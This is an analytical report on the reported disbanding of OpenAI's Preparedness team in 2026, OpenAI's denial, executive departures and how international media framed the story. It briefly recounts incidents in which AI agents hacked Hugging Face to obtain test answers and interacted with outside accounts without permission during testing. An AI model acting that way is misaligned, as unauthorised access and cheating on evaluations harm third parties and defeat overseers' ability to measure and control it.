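Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that Meta blamed an outside testing company for mistakenly leaving its model with internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services without permission during its tests. Members of Congress mentioned the disclosure in a letter to Altman (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general had already sent him a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney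 General's Office, 2026).

These cases make it harder to blame the Hugging Face incident on carelessness specific to OpenAI. They also suggest that the danger the Preparedness team was supposed to measure had become a practical problem across the industry.

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not confirmed this and continued to rate Sol as High. OpenAI's 7 August warning about the Critical threshold concerned Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

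That day, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Axios reported that a White House official had confirmed that OpenAI told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

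OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, the company was using the Preparedness Framework to justify one of the most costly safety decisions it had made publicly.

### Who left

Five departures came up again and again in coverage of OpenAI that August.

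| Person | Post | Kind of post | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of Mission Alignment | Research on AI's effects on society | Resigned about 7 July |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Safety | Wired reported it on 10 July |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Ethics | Left in July; the Financial Times reported it on 10 August |
| Brad Lightcap | Head of special projects, formerly chief operating officer | Commercial | Announced on 11 August |
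| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Commercial | Public by 13 August |

Heidecke's exit matters most for the Preparedness team because his responsibilities included the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that he left after a reorganization that merged the safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay or block a release. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers.

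Bakalar had joined OpenAI in August 2025 from Meta, where she was chief ethicist. OpenAI did not announce her departure, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Achiam's job was only loosely connected to safety by then. Gizmodo reported that he resigned in early July, but The Decoder still called him an OpenAI researcher at the end of the month, so he may have stayed for a while after resigning.

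Sandhini Agarwal also left in July, Axios reported. Her departure drew less attention but may have been just as important. She was chair of the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, but it is unclear whether she still held that position when she left.

Lightcap and Dresser had no comparable safety role. Lightcap joined in 2018, built many of the company's business departments and was chief operating officer until April 2026. He said he was leaving to "start something new" and believed in OpenAI "more than ever", according to Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. Dresser ran sales to businesses for less than a year. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* mistakenly called her the chief financial officer. Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, and Axios both reported that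 she was chief revenue officer.

Axios argued that strategy explained the changes better than the usual turnover at AI companies. Its source said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another source called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming executives. This explanation fits Dresser's departure well, since OpenAI immediately replaced her with Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, but it is much less convincing for the safety and ethics posts. Axios listed those exits separately and noted a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization.

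Money may also have played a part. OpenAI had recently let employees sell shares, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million. Unlike Leike in 2024, none of the five appears to have publicly blamed the company's approach to safety.

### The planned stock market listing

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by the time Heidecke left. US rules let a company file with the regulator before it publishes its finances, so outsiders knew little about the terms. Reuters wrote in July that the listing could come before the end of the year and would help raise the billions OpenAI needed to grow. Forlini put the possible valuation at more than $1 trillion.

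OpenAI was growing quickly but had fallen behind its main rival, Anthropic. CTech, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at about $40 billion, up more than 66% since the end of 2025, and Anthropic's at an estimated $47 billion. The gap gave OpenAI an obvious reason to change its sales leadership before a listing. Critics could also cite it as a motive for disbanding a safety team, but Axios, which connected the executive departures to the listing, offered no evidence that the listing plans had affected safety staff.

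### What the employees' petition asked for

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It did not ask anyone to pause now. The signatories worried that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

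A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 330 from OpenAI and 533 from Anthropic. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324. OpenAI's signatories included Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Some signatories were very worried. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Achiam also signed but wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported.

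Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, so the petition should not be mistaken for a staff revolt against the company. The signatories asked for government help with a risk that OpenAI already tracked in its Preparedness Framework as AI self-improvement. They published the petition before the Financial Times reported on the Preparedness team, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI's employees thought of the team's reported disbanding.

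## The report and OpenAI's denial

The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that Dylan Scandinaro, who was head of the Preparedness team, has left that role and that OpenAI has separate leaders for separate kinds of catastrophic risk. They disagree about whether there is still a team around those leaders.

### What the Financial Times reported

Most outlets that covered the story retold the FT report and did little reporting of their own. Three of the fuller English accounts are from CTech, an Israeli technology site; TNW (The Next Web); and The Verge, which published O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*. They agree on the main points, so they probably follow the FT report closely.

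All three wrote that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing teams by subject, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. TNW and O'Brien dated this to the end of July. TNW added that senior staff in those teams were now responsible for the work, but nobody named them. CTech noted that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had not eliminated preparedness work altogether. None of the three accounts suggests that OpenAI had stopped testing its models.

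O'Brien reported that Scandinaro would now concentrate on the implications of "recursive self-improving" AI. The Preparedness Framework calls this risk AI self-improvement, so Scandinaro kept only one of the three subjects he had been in charge of. TNW called the new job narrower than his old one and "on most accounts a harder one".

CTech and O'Brien both described the change as another step away from an earlier OpenAI organized around research. Their wording is similar enough that both probably took the idea from the Financial Times. Both listed the AGI Readiness team as an earlier closure, but O'Brien also listed Superalignment, while CTech listed Mission Alignment.

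The Financial Times also described unhappy staff. TNW wrote that repeated reshuffles had frustrated them. CTech also mentioned burnout and quoted an anonymous source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball".

This quotation suggests that people in or around OpenAI were worried that August, but it doesn't show that the reported disbanding of the Preparedness team was the reason. CTech placed it after a list of executive departures and just before a passage on OpenAI's competition with Anthropic and its planned stock market listing. "They" probably means OpenAI's leaders, but "the ball" could mean safety, the business or both. CTech also didn't say whether the source worked at OpenAI.

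O'Brien and TNW both wrote that Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". Leike used those words when he resigned in May 2024, so the Financial Times may have been quoting his old posts rather than a reaction to the news about the Preparedness team.

The accounts also differ slightly on timing. CTech wrote that OpenAI disbanded the team "just days" after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, while TNW wrote that it did so weeks after the models escaped. Both can be right, because the main attack began on 8 July and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. TNW also pointed out that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August, after the team had reportedly been disbanded. It said that this sequence didn't prove a connection, and that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the work.

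### When the report appeared

Dates given for the Financial Times report range from 14 to 17 August, but it must have been published by Sunday 16 August, because two other items about the story have that date. One is *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the public monitor of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The other is a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* (2026), which uses The Verge's headline.

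At 08:45 UTC on Monday 17 August, the technology site Engadget published a widely read article by Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

The Financial Times probably published its report on the Preparedness team on the weekend of 15–16 August, though late on Friday 14 August is also possible. That Friday, Axios published a long list of OpenAI's recent departures, with a section on the safety and alignment teams. It cited a Financial Times article about the head of ethics and a Wired report about a reorganization, but didn't mention the Preparedness team. Axios would very likely have included the news if it had been out. OpenAI denied the report on Tuesday 18 August.

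### Brockman's explanation

According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company restructured because its technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and because the new arrangement would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

Other leaders at OpenAI had been making this argument for weeks. When the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and had far less time between releases. As a result, he wrote, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Wired). The change at the end of July may have been a later stage of the same reorganization.

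Chen's reason fits the July merger better than it fits the reported breakup of the Preparedness team. Putting all the safety teams under one executive should make them easier to coordinate. Moving the biology and cybersecurity specialists into different teams could make coordination harder, unless someone above them brings their work together.

There is still a reasonable case for the move. TNW argued that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that the people who write its assessments aren't the ones closest to the models. Putting specialists inside the teams that build the systems places the analysis next to the engineering. TNW said many security organizations had reorganized this way and considered it an improvement.

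Brockman's words don't establish whether the team still exists, because in the passages CTech quoted he spoke of integration and neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI had disbanded anything. It is unclear when he said this and to whom. If he was answering questions from the Financial Times, OpenAI had a chance to dispute the story before it ran. But Brockman also wrote a blog post that week, quoted by Axios, about changes among OpenAI's executives. If his remarks on integration came from a general statement like that post, he may not have been talking specifically about the Preparedness team.

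### Who said "streamlining"

There is little evidence that OpenAI called the change "streamlining", though many readers came away thinking it had. Dent put the word in quotation marks in his headline but didn't say who had used it. TNW then wrote that "the company calls it a streamlining process", citing Engadget. Neither CTech nor O'Brien used the word, and it isn't in the remarks by Brockman that CTech quoted.

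Dent's headline presented the disbanding as one part of a "streamlining" process, which the summary under it called a restructuring, so whoever chose the word "streamlining" was probably describing a wider reorganization of the company. The word may have come from the FT report, either as a quotation from someone at OpenAI or as the newspaper's own description.

"Streamlining" suggests saving money, while Brockman claimed that the change would make safety work better. A critic who quotes "streamlining" as OpenAI's reason for closing the team is relying on a word that no named person at OpenAI is known to have used about the change.

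The phrase "side quests" has a similar history. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), Fidji Simo, then one of Altman's most senior deputies, told staff in March not to be "distracted by side quests". Dent and TNW both attributed the phrase to Altman instead, saying he had told staff to cut back on side quests and concentrate on the main business. TNW then asked whether OpenAI now counted safety as a side quest.

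Simo used the phrase at least four months before the reported disbanding, though Altman may have repeated it later. TNW cited Sora, OpenAI's video app, as a side quest the company had dropped, but conceded that OpenAI had never described safety that way.

### The denial of 18 August

An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety".

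These three subjects are the three categories in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect saying that someone was responsible for each risk for which its policy sets High and Critical thresholds. The spokesperson didn't name the three leaders. Scandinaro may lead the work on AI self-improvement, since the Financial Times reported that he was moving to that subject.

The statement to TNW would have been more convincing if it had named a new head of the Preparedness team, given the number of staff, or said that the three research leaders belong to the team. A company could truthfully say that it had a leader for each risk even if those leaders worked in three different parts of the organization.

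On the other hand, the first sentence of OpenAI's statement is a flat denial. OpenAI issued no such denial when reporters asked about Superalignment and Mission Alignment, and said instead that the work would continue elsewhere. It could easily have said the same this time, so the denial is some evidence against the report.

Zeff reported that in July Chen had made Jain interim head of safety systems, a position under Glaese. The spokesperson called her head of safety without the word "interim", so OpenAI may have given her the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. If she still reported to Glaese, the people assessing catastrophic risks were two levels below the vice president of research and safety.

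That would be a change from how OpenAI had described its structure three months earlier. Zico Kolter, the board member who works on AI security, explained the company's safety groups in May, during the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item from The Verge's live coverage of the trial, gives his list:

- a group for safety systems, responsible for testing models and building in protections;
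- the Preparedness team, responsible for applying the Preparedness Framework;
- an alignment team, which helps to train models to follow human values;
- a model policy team, which writes the rules for how models should behave;
- other teams that carry out investigations.

Kolter listed Preparedness and safety systems separately. If the research leaders for catastrophic risk now report to the head of safety systems, Preparedness may have become part of her organization and lost its separate standing without OpenAI disbanding it. But the two groups were not clearly separated before, since Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had also been responsible for preparedness evaluations.

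### How Engadget and The Next Web corrected their stories

Both sites corrected their articles on 18 August, in quite different ways.

Engadget gave Dent's article a new headline, added OpenAI's denial and apologized. It wrote in its correction that the only change to the team was a new head. A reader who saw only the corrected page would conclude that the original story was wrong about nearly everything except Scandinaro's move.

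TNW left its article unchanged and added a long note at the top. In the note, TNW quoted the denial and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. TNW said OpenAI's description matched the division of work in its article, which was therefore "not in dispute". It also admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing and should have.

The two corrections are inconsistent. If the change of head was the only change, OpenAI did not move responsibility for biology and cybersecurity into other teams at the end of July. In that case, either the research leaders were already in place under Scandinaro or the Financial Times was wrong about where they sit in the organization. But TNW treated the move into existing teams as something both sides accepted.

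TNW's claim goes further than the statement it quoted. OpenAI confirmed that different people lead the work on different risks, but it did not say that they belong to "existing teams", the part of the FT report that implied a breakup. Engadget's version is also weak in one respect, because it relies on OpenAI's account of its own organization. Neither site reported independent evidence of how the staff were working after July.

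TNW's note made another questionable claim, that OpenAI "had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports". OpenAI may not have said publicly that preparedness work in particular reported to Jain, but Wired had reported her appointment to Heidecke's job on 10 July, and TNW itself had reported it the next day.

TNW's correction is more useful to readers trying to work out what happened, because it quotes OpenAI's denial next to the claims OpenAI was answering. Engadget's new headline did more to stop the spread of a disputed claim, particularly among people who read only headlines.

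### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

| Question | What the accounts say | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does Scandinaro still lead the team? | The FT report has him moving to AI self-improvement, and Engadget's correction also describes a change of head | Agreed that he does not |
| Who leads it now? | Research leaders for three risks report to Jain; the statement to TNW names no separate head of the team | Unclear |
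| Does the team still exist as a unit? | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it; OpenAI says it has not | Disputed |
| Do different people lead on different risks? | Both sides say so, but OpenAI has not said whether those people sit in one team or several | Agreed in part |
| How many people work on it? | Kolter's figure of about 200 covers all of OpenAI's safety staff | Unknown |
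| Who sees all the risks together? | Jain as a manager and the Safety Advisory Group as reviewers; TNW had written that no single team did | Unclear |
| Did anyone lose a job? | TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have; Dent mentioned staff cuts but named no source | Unknown |

Who sees all the risks together may matter most for safety, because dangers can combine. For example, a model that is good at both breaking into computers and AI research might be more dangerous than separate tests of each ability would suggest. The Safety Advisory Group reviews all the results, but it depends on reports from the staff who run the tests, so it is a poor substitute for people who work on all three risks every day.

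Outsiders also can't easily tell who was running the group in August. Sandhini Agarwal, its chair in April 2025, left the company in July, and her one-year term should have ended by about spring 2026 unless OpenAI extended it.

TNW overstated one consequence of the reported disbanding when it wrote that, under the old structure, "a named team owned that call" once a model reached the Critical threshold. Under the Framework, that decision belongs to the chief executive or a delegate. The Preparedness team supplied the evidence but could not stop a release on its own.

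### How both accounts could be partly true

Suppose that OpenAI moved Scandinaro to AI self-improvement without replacing him, and that the biology and cybersecurity specialists kept doing the same work but now reported to Jain. Someone at the company could fairly tell a reporter that the team had been disbanded, because it no longer had its own manager. A spokesperson could also truthfully say that the team still existed, because its members were still doing their jobs and still called themselves Preparedness.

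This version fits most of the evidence, including the separate leaders in both accounts, Scandinaro's move, and Engadget's statement that only the head had changed. It doesn't fit the Financial Times' claim that the work had gone to senior staff within existing teams, unless the newspaper's sources regarded Jain's organization as one of those teams.

OpenAI could also have broken up the group more thoroughly, for example by moving the biology specialists to one team and the cybersecurity specialists to another, and kept "Preparedness" as a name for their work under the Framework. In that case the FT report would be right in substance, and the denial would be true only in a loose sense of "team".

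The team's status was similarly ambiguous in 2025, when it had no head and OpenAI said that several teams shared its work. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the work was divided partly by task, with groups for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI later hired Scandinaro to lead Preparedness, and Kolter was still describing a Preparedness team in May 2026. By the standard of the FT report, OpenAI might already have disbanded the team once and then brought it back.

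The 2025 episode makes OpenAI's denial more believable, since the company has shown that it can spread preparedness work across several teams without disbanding the Preparedness team. It also makes the denial less reassuring, because if the team can exist with no head and with its work shared among other groups, its existence is weak evidence that OpenAI is watching well for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI could settle which version is correct by saying who manages the biology and cybersecurity leaders day to day, whether they share a budget and staff, and how many people worked on Preparedness before and after the end of July. Its statement of 18 August answered only part of the first question and none of the others.

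OpenAI returned to the wider subject on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is organized by the stages of a model's life. It covers containing models during research, then testing and monitoring them while staff use them internally, and finally protecting against misuse after release. Another section covers responding to incidents and disclosing them. None of the headings concerns how OpenAI organizes its safety staff.

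## How media in different countries told the story

The FT report spread for almost 40 hours before OpenAI's denial appeared in the coverage. IT Home's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese news item, went up on the portal ifeng at 07:03 Beijing time on Monday 17 August, just after midnight in London. By Monday evening, sites in Spain, Hungary, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and Brazil had run the story. TNW added the denial to its article at 16:30 Central European time on Tuesday.

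These outlets appear to have worked from the FT report and from English articles that retold it, so a dozen headlines in nine languages count as only one piece of evidence about what happened inside OpenAI. The articles differ in the context they added to the news: the Hugging Face incident, the planned stock market listing or the earlier closures of safety teams.

### Headlines that went further than the articles

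The Brazilian site Canaltech ran the most dramatic headline. Fischer's (2026) article was titled *OpenAI desmancha equipe responsável por "conter" rebelião de IAs* ("OpenAI dismantles team responsible for 'containing' AI rebellion"). The article itself opens much more plainly, describing a team that assessed whether models posed serious risks and developed ways to reduce them. Two of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework, biology and hacking, largely concern what people could do with a model's help, so "rebellion" is a poor summary of the team's work.

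Fischer dated the FT report to Sunday 16 August, which fits the other evidence. But he wrongly wrote that Anthropic had hired Scandinaro in February. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic.

The Ukrainian site Gagadget took a similar line. In *OpenAI розформувала команду, яка рятувала світ від «злого» ШІ*, Doroshenko described a team that had been saving the world from "evil" AI and wrote that it had "officially" ceased to exist at the end of July. The word presented a newspaper's report as a company announcement, but OpenAI had made no such announcement, and a day later it denied the closure. The Macedonian outlet Pari also used "officially", in a headline shown on the news aggregator TIME.mk's page *БЕЗБЕДНОСНИОТ СКАНДАЛ НЕ БЕШЕ ДОВОЛЕН* ("The security scandal was not enough").

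In Germany, *OpenAI löst Krisen-Team für KI-Sicherheit auf* (2026), on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten, called Preparedness a "crisis team", a term that suggests emergency responders, though the team mainly tested models for dangerous abilities. The summary was more careful, citing insiders and using "soll", a verb German journalists use for claims they have not confirmed.

Spanish journalists can use the conditional for the same purpose. In the first sentence of *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA*, an article for the technology site Hipertextual, Miranda (2026) wrote that OpenAI "habría disuelto" the team, roughly "is said to have dissolved" it. But the headline uses the plain present tense, and the line beneath it states as fact that the company "eliminated" the division. The headline of *OpenAI disuelve su equipo de seguridad de IA y reparte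 sus funciones* (Qué!, 2026), from another Spanish site, refers to "its AI safety team", which suggests that OpenAI had only one.

Two non-English headlines presented the report as unconfirmed. In Hungary, PCWPlus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI* begins with the word for "allegedly", and IT Home's headline includes a phrase meaning roughly "word has it that". In English, Dent used "reportedly". All three headlines were still accurate after OpenAI's denial, while those without such a qualifier now presented one side of a dispute as fact.

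### The link to the Hugging Face incident

Several outlets stressed that the reported disbanding came soon after the Hugging Face incident. CTech, the English edition of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, wrote that the timing was "likely to draw particular scrutiny". It added that similar cases at Anthropic and Meta had made a theoretical danger look more immediate. It did not claim that the incident had caused the change.

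Miranda went further and said the move came "at the worst possible moment". He also wrote that an agent had gone mad and hacked a startup. The Macedonian headlines centered on the word "despite". One, from the outlet USB, called the change a dramatic move OpenAI made despite the incident, and the text under it described a test model that had refused to obey.

The word "despite" implies that OpenAI should have treated the incident as a reason to keep the team. That is a reasonable opinion, but it doesn't explain why the company acted. The outlets' only evidence was the order of events, which fits several explanations. OpenAI might have decided that the old arrangement had failed, or that specialists would be more useful inside the teams building the models, or it might have been finishing a reorganization already under way. Wired had reported the merger of the safety and research teams on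 10 July, ten days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, so the wider reorganization can't have begun as a response to the incident.

The talk of madness, disobedience and rebellion also misdescribes what the models did. OpenAI said in July that they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. They were pursuing the goal they had been given, but by means nobody had allowed. Readers who picture a machine turning against its makers will look for hostility, but the practical problem was that a capable system cheated.

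IT Home was more restrained. It did not name Hugging Face, but gave a model going out of control and breaking into another company as an example of the extreme scenarios the team worked on. This linked the incident to the team's subject matter without addressing cause.

### The stock market listing

OpenAI's planned listing was the other popular piece of context. In Israel, Walla's *בדרך להנפקה* (2026) opened its headline with "On the way to an IPO", an initial public offering of shares. In Hungary, HWSW's *Feloszlatta a mesterséges intelligencia által potenciálisan okozott katasztrofális kockázatokat felmérő csoportját* began by saying that another team had "fallen victim" to the restructuring before the listing. The outlets made claims of very different strength:

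| Outlet | How it connected the listing to the team | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Walla | OpenAI dismantled the team "on the way to an IPO" | Places the two side by side |
| IT Home | The news came as OpenAI prepared for an IPO | Places the two side by side |
| Qué! | The move came during a "pre-IPO restructuring" | Suggests that the change belonged to the restructuring |
| Miranda | The changes were said to be part of "optimization" before the IPO | Reports a connection, in the conditional |
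| HWSW | The team fell victim to the restructuring before the listing | Asserts a cause |
| Fischer | The company described the "cut" as "streamlining" before the listing | Attributes the connection to OpenAI |

Fischer's version would be the most damaging to OpenAI if it were right, because in it the company itself ties the change to the share sale. But no named person at OpenAI is known to have called the change "streamlining". The order of publication suggests that the word reached Canaltech through Engadget. IT Home published its item hours before Dent's article and mentioned the listing, but not "streamlining" or Altman's supposed instruction to cut side projects. Fischer and Miranda published later the same day, and both included the instruction and either "streamlining" or a Spanish equivalent. They could each have taken these details directly from the Financial Times, so this evidence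 is suggestive at best.

None of these accounts explains how breaking up the Preparedness team would help OpenAI sell shares. Cost-cutting seems an unlikely reason, since TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and HWSW itself remarked that the team, unlike the video app Sora, had not been shut down for using too many resources. Investors might equally prefer a company with a visible team for catastrophic risk, particularly after OpenAI's models had hacked another business. The listing may explain why OpenAI was reorganizing so much at once, but it doesn't explain why the changes included this team.

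### A neutral reorganization

The Russian site iXBT mentioned neither the incident nor the listing. Its writer, who uses the pen name Darth Sahara, called the change a move "from a separate team to distributed responsibility". In *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, Darth Sahara (2026) also pointed out that the Preparedness Framework remained in force and that testing a model is only one layer of protection. Safety also depends on isolating the system an agent runs on, restricting its network access and monitoring it.

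That is a fair argument, but the article weakens it by omitting Hugging Face. Isolation and monitoring were the layers that had failed in July, and a reader who knew this would have more reason to ask who was checking the other layers. The article did acknowledge that OpenAI would lose its separate unit focused on the worst scenarios.

Doroshenko's article appeared about 40 minutes later and makes many of the same points in nearly the same order, though it credits the Financial Times. It changes two of them. It presents Darth Sahara's general remark about layers of protection as part of OpenAI's own strategy, with "distributed responsibility" as one of the layers. The Russian article noted that OpenAI still called the Framework the foundation of its approach, while Doroshenko wrote that the company was assuring people that its assessment system would not suffer.

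The assurance seems to come from the statement OpenAI published with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. That was two months before the reported disbanding, so that statement can't have been a promise about its effects. Doroshenko was less trusting in his own comments, though. He wrote that skeptics might see a loss of focus and that the people taking over the work probably had plenty of other things to do.

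PCWPlus handled the same material better. It told readers that the alleged end of the team did not necessarily mean the end of the policy with the same name, and it dated OpenAI's statement to May. It still found the news no more reassuring than the earlier closures, and it asked who would now assess the risks, how independently they could do so, and who would have the right to stop a model if tests showed serious danger.

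The answer to the last question doesn't depend on a separate Preparedness team, since the 2025 Framework leaves that decision to the chief executive.

### How much the country mattered

Gagadget publishes in seven languages, and the web addresses of its seven versions of the story show that the framing had little to do with nationality. The Ukrainian and Russian editions described the team as saving the world from evil AI. The English, German and Spanish editions called it the third safety team to be disbanded in two years. The French edition described it as a team that assessed the risks of OpenAI's most powerful models, and the Polish edition asked whether closing it would make AI safer.

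One publisher ran four different versions of the story. iXBT and Gagadget, from two countries at war with each other, published closely matching articles. In Hungary, PCWPlus hedged in its headline, while HWSW did not. Editors' tastes and which English article each writer worked from probably explain more of the variation than any national attitude to AI.

### Three different ways to count to three

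"Third safety team in two years" was the most memorable form of the argument that OpenAI has a habit of closing such teams. Gagadget used the phrase in three editions, and the German IT company famesystems used it on 18 August in *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). Other outlets listed earlier closures, but they did not all list the same teams.

| Who made the list | Earlier teams on it | Place of Preparedness |
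|---|---|---|
| PCWPlus, IT Home and O'Brien in The Verge | Superalignment, AGI Readiness | Third |
| CTech | AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment | Third |
| Data Phoenix, in February 2026 | Superalignment, Mission Alignment | Third, if one adds it to the list |
| A list of every closure since 2024 | Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment | Fourth |

CTech's selection better fits a literal reading of "in two years", which covers AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, about 26 months before the reported end of Preparedness. A list that includes Superalignment therefore covers a slightly longer period, and its omission of Mission Alignment needs explaining.

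OpenAI called Mission Alignment a support function, which is an argument for leaving it off the list. But Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted an earlier company description that said the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". By that description, it belongs on the list. Because OpenAI's accounts of the team conflict, counts of three and four are both defensible as long as the writer names the teams.

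A larger weakness is that all these counts include the Preparedness team, whose closure OpenAI disputes. If the denial is accurate, the total since 2024 is three at most, and the strict two-year figure is two. Because the counts assume the FT report is right, they can't be used as evidence for it.

News coverage was presenting OpenAI's closures of safety teams as a series before August 2026. When OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in 2024, Newsio ran the headline *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*. PCWPlus used the phrase "another safety team" in Hungarian 22 months later.

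IT Home described the series as a gradual dismantling of OpenAI's earlier, more forward-looking way of working. Like O'Brien and TNW, it presented Jan Leike's May 2024 complaint about "shiny products" as a comment to the Financial Times.

### How August 2026 compares with the earlier closures

The reported closure resembles the earlier ones in that each time OpenAI moved, or reportedly moved, people or their duties to other teams, and someone described the work as continuing. The earlier closures make the FT report easier to believe because they show that OpenAI's leaders are willing to dissolve such a team.

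| Team | How the news came out | OpenAI's response | What the team's leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Press reports after both leaders had resigned | Confirmed it | Left the company |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Its head announced it | Does not appear to have contradicted him | Left the company |
| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Platformer reported it | Confirmed that the members had new roles | Became chief futurist |
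| Preparedness, reportedly July 2026 | The Financial Times reported it | Denied it | Reportedly moved to AI self-improvement |

The clearest difference is how OpenAI responded. The company confirmed that it had ended Superalignment, as Gulf News reported at the time, and told Ropek that Mission Alignment's members had new roles. In August 2026, it rejected the report's central claim.

The change could mean that the facts were different this time, or that OpenAI, which is about to sell shares, has more reason to fight a damaging story than it had in 2024. But the share sale also means it has more to lose from a false public statement. The earlier cases support both sides, because OpenAI has closed such teams before and has usually admitted it.

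Scandinaro's reported move is unusual too, because he stayed at OpenAI and kept part of his old work. That looks more like a division of labor than the collapse of Superalignment did, although the Financial Times also described a division of labor.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires tests for catastrophic risk, no matter who runs them. No published policy required the company to continue Superalignment's research after that team was gone. But if the tests got worse, harm could come with the next release, much sooner than any harm from ending Superalignment's research.

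### Where the denial reached

The articles of 17 August could not have included OpenAI's answer, because TNW and Engadget published it only the next day. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the corrected version of TNW's article, has a new headline with the words "what changed, and what is disputed". The page title that browsers display kept the original wording, that OpenAI had "split up" the team.

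The claim lasted longer on the OECD monitor, whose entry dated 16 August states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and reassigned its duties. On 9 September, three weeks after the denial, the entry still made this claim and did not mention that OpenAI disputed it.

The page labels the summary and reasoning in that entry as AI-generated. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The software classified the story as a hazard because removing dedicated oversight could make future harm more likely. That reasoning assumes the oversight was removed, which is the most contested part of the FT report.

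The labels are also odd, because the explanation mentions biological weapons but the entry lists businesses as the affected group and the harms as reputational and economic. The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. Anyone who writes that the OECD classified the disbanding as a hazard is citing a program's interpretation of a news article.

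## What safety researchers and former OpenAI staff said, and the case for a separate team

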